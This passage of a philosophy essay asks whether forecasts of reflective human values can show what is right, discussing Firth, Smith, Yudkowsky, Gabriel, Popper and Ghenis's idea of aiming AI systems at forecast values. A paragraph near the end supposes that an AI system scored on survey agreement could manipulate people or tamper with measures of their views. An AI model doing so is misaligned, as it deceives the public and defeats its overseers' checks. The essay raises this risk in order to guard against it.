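A large majority may be weaker evidence than it looks. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if many voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is very likely to be right. With 101 voters who each have a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 0.4 chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. The participants in the programme also read the same material and share many of the same emotions, so one misleading briefing could mislead most of them at once.

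The evidential principle at least doesn't lead to relativism, since it treats the wrongness of torture as something that doesn't depend on the vote.

### Rightness as what ideal reflectors would endorse

Other philosophers have proposed that ideal endorsement is what makes something right. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth suggested that to call an act right is to say, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine what everyone involved would experience. She is consistent, has no personal stake in the outcome or attachment to anyone in particular, and is otherwise a normal person. A judge trying her own son falls short of this ideal because she loves him, and so does a general who has never pictured what his bombs do to a family.

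If Firth is right, someone who correctly predicts that every ideal observer would disapprove of torture has learned that torture is wrong. But the programme's participants aren't ideal observers, so even on Firth's theory their vote is only evidence of what an ideal observer would think.

The philosopher Michael Smith gave a related account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks a person has reason to do whatever she would want her actual self to do if she were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs, knowing the relevant facts, and having coherent desires. In an example Smith takes from Gary Watson, a squash player who has just lost is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would calmly shake hands. But his rational self, knowing how angry he actually is, would advise him to stay away from his opponent.

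Smith expects fully rational people to agree on what to do in any situation, whatever desires they started with. Gabriel groups him with Kant, as someone who thinks rationality leads people to universal ends much like the moral law. Smith's theory depends on fully rational people agreeing, and he accepts that if they would not, there would be no moral facts of the kind that ordinary moral talk assumes.

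Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition can also serve as a theory of what "right" means, separate from his proposal for what an AI system should do. According to the website LessWrong, what is right is whatever a person's way of making decisions would lead to if it were extended with more knowledge, more arguments and more self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family, for example, might give it up after a long conversation about what revenge does to societies.

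LessWrong compares rightness to a number. If there are six apples on a table, "six" is the result of counting them, not another object beside them, and everyone who counts properly gets the same result. Rightness would be the result of a far more complicated calculation, which starts from what we value now and takes in the arguments that could change our minds. It has to leave out anything that would change our minds without being a good argument, such as a flickering pattern on a screen that took control of the viewer's brain.

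Yudkowsky's theory fixes the meaning of "right" to your actual mind, so a pill that made you want to kill people would change what you want without making killing right. If "right" instead meant whatever you would want after reflection, killing might become right once you had swallowed the pill. The same reasoning applies to a government that indoctrinates its citizens until they endorse torture. A forecaster could predict their answers accurately, but those answers would not affect what the rest of us mean when we ask whether torture is right.

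One objection to defining "good" as "what extrapolated volition would favour" is that it would then be pointless to ask whether what it favours is good, yet that question seems sensible. A reply on LessWrong is that two things can be identical without this being obvious, so it may take a lot of thought to see. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the two are identical in this case.

Under this theory, a forecast could be strong evidence about what is right. In LessWrong's example, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI system told you that you wouldn't want to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, you would have learned something about whether eating cows is right. But the theory fixes the meaning of "right" separately for each person at a particular moment, so a forecast of what most of humanity would conclude is relevant to what you mean by "right" only if you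 would reach the same conclusion.

### How relativism can return

Suppose two ideal observers know the same facts about a captured terrorist, and one approves of torturing him while the other disapproves. Under Firth's definition, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, so the torture isn't right. If an act is wrong only when every ideal observer would disapprove of it, the torture isn't wrong either.

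A defender of the theory could accept that some moral questions have no answer. She could also say that torture is right relative to people whose ideal selves would approve of it and wrong relative to everyone else, which is metaethical relativism. Or she could let the majority of ideal reflectors decide. But then, if 51 per cent of them rejected torture, it would stop being wrong if two in a hundred changed their minds. It is hard to believe that the prisoner's claim not to be tortured depends on so narrow a margin.

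Ghenis expects that, even after reflection, some people would put individual liberty first and others collective welfare. If being right is the same thing as being endorsed after reflection, a law that restricts liberty to improve welfare could be wrong relative to the first group and right relative to the second. His reply that "that's not relativism; that's prediction" would then fail, because his prediction and this view of rightness would together imply relativism.

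The evidence on whether reflection leads people to agree is mixed, so nobody can say how often this problem would arise. It might not arise for gratuitous cruelty, even if people never agreed about liberty and welfare.

LessWrong classes extrapolated volition as a form of moral realism because there is a fact about what each calculation would produce. It also discusses an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, which doesn't disagree with us about what is right because it isn't trying to do what is right. This is reasonable to say of a paperclip machine but less convincing for two people. If a supporter and an opponent of torture would end up with different views after extrapolation, they would mean different things by "right". Their argument would be like one between people in different towns about whether it is raining, which is a comparison relativists themselves use.

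### The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard asks us to imagine an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows every relevant fact, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and has perfectly consistent desires, so he could reflect for a century and still want to torture people. Gabriel reports that Hume thought full information and skill at choosing means were compatible with any aim, including harming oneself or others, so Hume would have accepted that such a person is possible.

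If being right just is being endorsed after ideal reflection, torture seems to be right for a Caligula who would still endorse it after such reflection. Firth can exclude him because an ideal observer must be dispassionate and otherwise normal, and Caligula is neither. But a critic will ask why the observer must be normal. If Firth included that condition because normal people dislike torture, his definition already assumes that torture is wrong.

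Smith has to say that Caligula isn't fully rational after all and explain what mistake he has made. Derek Parfit thought that some aims are irrational however well they fit together. His example, quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, is a man who cares about all of his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although on Tuesday he will mind the agony as much as anyone. Most people feel that he is making a mistake, even if he never contradicts himself. The essay uses this example to argue that it isn't obvious, though it might be true, that any level of intelligence could go with any goal.

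Sharon Street defends the opposite view, that people's reasons depend on what they already value, so a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture. She argues that this is easier to accept once we imagine such characters in enough detail, which we rarely do. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disagrees with her, describes how she imagines Parfit's man. If his preferences change every Tuesday at midnight, his earlier selves will plot to make sure that his Tuesday self suffers. He then seems less like an ordinary person with one silly preference and more like several people with opposing aims who share a body. A coherent Caligula would be at least as strange. Real cruel people usually also want to be loved or admired, so their cruelty may be wrong by their own values. The rest of us also have plenty of reason to stop Caligula, even if he has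 reason to torture.

Gibbard doesn't accept that Caligula ought to torture people. He thinks that saying what someone ought to do expresses a plan for what to do in that person's situation. A person can plan not to torture anyone, even if she had Caligula's desires. So she can say that Caligula ought not to torture people, without expecting this to persuade him.

A forecast that humanity would reject torture depends on what people are like as well as how long they think. One Caligula among eight billion people makes no difference to a forecast about what most people would reject, but if most people shared his desires, a good forecaster would predict that they would endorse torture.

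### Forecasts in fair collective decisions

Gabriel thinks people who design powerful AI systems should look for fair principles rather than the true moral theory. He argues that even someone who discovered the truth about morality probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason. Thoughtful people go on disagreeing about how to live, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Someone who built her own moral theory into a powerful technology would be imposing it on people who disagree, and Gabriel warns that this could become a form of domination.

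Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people already accept for different reasons. Human rights are his main example. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have tended to reduce harm. Protection from physical violence has especially wide support, which makes a ban on torture a good candidate. Gabriel also wants agreement to be stable, so that people keep endorsing a principle after seeing it in practice. Forecasters can help with this by predicting whether people would still support a ban after its first hard case.

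Agreement on a principle may hide disagreement about what it means. Gabriel discusses a survey in which Jobin and colleagues found that 84 documents on AI ethics were converging on five principles, including justice and privacy, but differed over how to interpret and apply them. A forecast that humanity will endorse "fairness" could similarly come true without anyone knowing how to act on it.

He also considers asking what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, or combining their existing views by voting or some other rule. If a forecaster expects lasting disagreement, she can't assume that there is a neutral way to combine the views. Suppose three equally large groups rank liberty, welfare and the environment as follows:

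| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liberty | Welfare | Environment |
| B | Welfare | Environment | Liberty |
| C | Environment | Liberty | Welfare |

Even a perfect forecast of everyone's values wouldn't determine what the group should do. If two-thirds of people prefer liberty to welfare, two-thirds prefer welfare to the environment, and two-thirds prefer the environment to liberty, then whichever value is ranked first, a majority would prefer a different one. Condorcet discovered this problem, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one violates some mild, reasonable condition.

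Predicting that people would agree to something doesn't mean they have agreed to it. A landlord can't hold someone to a lease by showing that she would have signed it. Suppose a parliament is about to let judges authorise torture in emergencies, and 52 per cent of the public supports the bill. A forecaster gives a 63 per cent chance that most people would prefer a strict ban after studying the issue for six months. The forecast would be a good reason to postpone the vote and hold a citizens' assembly, or to make the law expire after two years, but it wouldn't entitle a court to treat the bill as if the public had already rejected it.

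This political use of forecasts doesn't require anyone to settle what makes torture wrong. But it isn't morally neutral, since Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. He also rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory should decide how people use AI there, and he thinks designers may need to rule out oppressive practices even where most people support them.

### Popper's criticism of moral futurism

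People who talk about "the right side of history" often treat a prediction as if it settled a moral argument. The American congressman John Lewis urged people to be on the right side of history because he believed they were accountable to their descendants. An article in Time says this outlook has inspired both courage against oppression and recklessness among oppressors. Prospect's *The wrongness of "the right side of history"* (2018) complains that the phrase has become a cliché, and notes that one of Donald Trump's advisers used it against Democrats during a government shutdown. It argues that history has no right side and that nothing guarantees progress.

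Karl Popper called the view that what will prevail is right "moral futurism". He discusses it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, in a chapter on the moral theory of historicism, his term for the belief that history follows laws towards a necessary end. Popper attributed to Hegel a related view, moral positivism, which takes existing arrangements as the standard of right. He thought moral futurism was no better in principle, because it only replaces those who hold power now with those who will hold it later.

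Popper wrote the book in New Zealand during the Second World War and called it part of his "war effort". In the summer of 1940, a well-informed observer might have forecast that fascism would win. If whatever will prevail is right, she would have had to conclude that fascism was right, and then change her mind as the war turned.

His criticism applies to anyone who uses a forecast for a particular date as a moral standard. For example, someone might extrapolate from the Red Cross surveys, predict majority support for torture in the 2040s, and conclude that opponents of torture are behind the times. The criticism doesn't apply to someone who treats a forecast as fallible evidence, or who uses it to decide when to consult the public.

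A conditional forecast is a more difficult case. If the conditions of reflection rule out force and propaganda, a view can't count as endorsed just because its supporters won a war. Someone who thinks that being right is being endorsed after ideal reflection is therefore not saying that might makes right. But she still has to explain why this predicted opinion has authority that other predicted opinions lack.

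In Society in Silico, Ghenis proposes "forecasting where values are heading", which sounds like moral futurism, but he also asks what people would want after reflection, which is a different question. The two could easily become the same in practice, because he plans to project reflective values partly by extending survey trends. To the extent that those trends result from party politics or television, an AI system that aimed for the projected values would be aiming for whatever was likely to prevail.

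Popper also argued that long-range forecasts of society are impossible. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he started from the premises that knowledge grows and that it affects what happens in society. We can't predict what we will know in the future, because if we could, we would know it already. So we can't predict the future course of society. This is a serious problem for a forecast of a century of reflection, because people might discover new moral arguments in that time.

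But a forecaster can sometimes predict a result without knowing how it will come about. A chess fan can be almost certain that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. So Popper's argument doesn't rule out estimating the probability that humanity would reject torture. It is, however, a good reason for forecasters to use wide intervals, and a strong objection to any claimed law of moral progress.

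### Forecasts as targets for AI systems

In Society in Silico, Ghenis wants AI systems to aim at the whole range of projected values, including the disagreements. A system should therefore choose actions that are good by the standards of several outlooks, avoid catastrophically violating any significant group's values, be cautious where outlooks conflict, and support conditions in which they can coexist.

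These instructions can conflict. Suppose an action scores +10 by the values of 90 per cent of people and −50 by the values of the other 10 per cent. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, so a system that maximised the average would take the action, but one that refused to violate a minority's values catastrophically might not. The average also depends on how the designers compare the two groups' scores. If they put the minority's score at −100 instead, the average falls to −1. Forecasting can't determine which scale is correct, and Ghenis acknowledges in his paper that he hasn't specified a rule for combining values.

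Ghenis's paper also differs in denying that forecast values have any normative authority. He says that correctly predicting what people would value in a world without scarcity wouldn't automatically justify building AI systems to promote those values. He wants forecasts to inform democratic debate alongside philosophical argument and people's current preferences.

The chapter contains a diagram in which a forecast of values feeds into a simulated election, whose result selects the policies to implement. If someone followed this plan literally, real people would live under policies chosen by simulated voters. That is hard to reconcile with the chapter's closing statement that simulation "doesn't replace human judgment", and the paper still describes long-term forecasts as aspirational targets. Ghenis seems to want forecasts to guide powerful systems without making the final decisions. That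 is easier to defend than the plan in the diagram, but he hasn't explained how an engineer would build such a system.

Gabriel distinguishes a minimal aim for AI, keeping systems close to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from the maximal aim of following the best possible values. A forecast could serve the minimal aim as a warning. If nearly everyone would reject an action under each of several reasonable kinds of reflection, the system would refuse to take it, or ask someone first. If the forecast was wrong, the result would usually be a delay or a missed opportunity. A system that actively pursued the values it forecast could do much more damage before anyone noticed the mistake.

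Using forecasts only as warnings limits the harm if the best forecast were that humanity would come to endorse torture. The system would lose one reason to refuse to torture, but its designers could keep all its other reasons, such as laws against torture and the prisoner's right not to be tortured.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts, manipulation and present preferences

Publishing a forecast can help make it come true, which weakens the outcome as evidence that the forecaster was right. Suppose 55 per cent of people in a country would reject torture if nobody published a forecast, and this share rises by 0.4 points for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 55. If a forecaster announces 75 per cent, the share rises to 55 + 0.4 × 20 = 63 per cent, so she misses by 12 points instead of 20 because her forecast changed opinion. If people adopted whatever view she announced, all her forecasts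 would come true even if her judgement were poor.

Keeping a forecast sealed until a survey is over prevents it from influencing the answers, but a forecast that nobody sees can't inform public debate. Researchers could instead measure its influence by showing it to a random half of their respondents and comparing the two halves. They could also publish the arguments they expect to persuade people, so that readers can assess those arguments as well as the prediction. Influence isn't always harmful. If a forecast that people will come to accept torture alarms opponents of torture into campaigning against it, they may be right to make the forecast fail.

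Critics also worry that forecasts could help manipulators. A government that wanted support for torture could use a good model to find which groups would be easiest to persuade and which messages would work on them. In Society in Silico, Ghenis accepts this risk but replies that all social science can be used this way. That reply is correct but limited, because most social scientists don't propose building powerful AI systems around their predictions. A system that scored well whenever surveys matched its forecast would have an incentive to change people's answers.

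Defining the target carefully would reduce this danger. If the target is what people would think after reflection without manipulation, a system can't get closer to it by manipulating them, just as the pill that makes someone want to kill doesn't make killing right. But a system needs some measurable sign of what people would think, and it could still interfere with that sign. Its operators should therefore test its forecasts against surveys and deliberative programmes run by people it can't influence. Ghenis also recommends that developers disclose their methods, check forecasts regularly against new data, and let people appeal against forecasts.

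Finally, officials might use forecasts to override what people want now. Imagine that a town votes against a nuclear waste store, and the government builds it anyway because a model predicts that residents would agree after a year of study. The residents could reasonably object that they were never given that year to study the question. In his paper, Ghenis calls it paternalistic to override people's stated preferences with forecasts, and he would prohibit this without a democratic mandate.

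Someone could object that present preferences shouldn't always prevail. Gabriel notes that people sometimes want to hurt others, and that people who have lived with deprivation may ask for less than they are owed. Governments and courts already overrule majorities to protect minorities. But a forecast is rarely the best justification for doing so. In the Red Cross survey, most respondents in Nigeria accepted torture to obtain information. If a Nigerian court forbids it, the court should appeal to the law and to what torture does to the prisoner. It could give those reasons even if every forecaster expected the majority never to change their minds.
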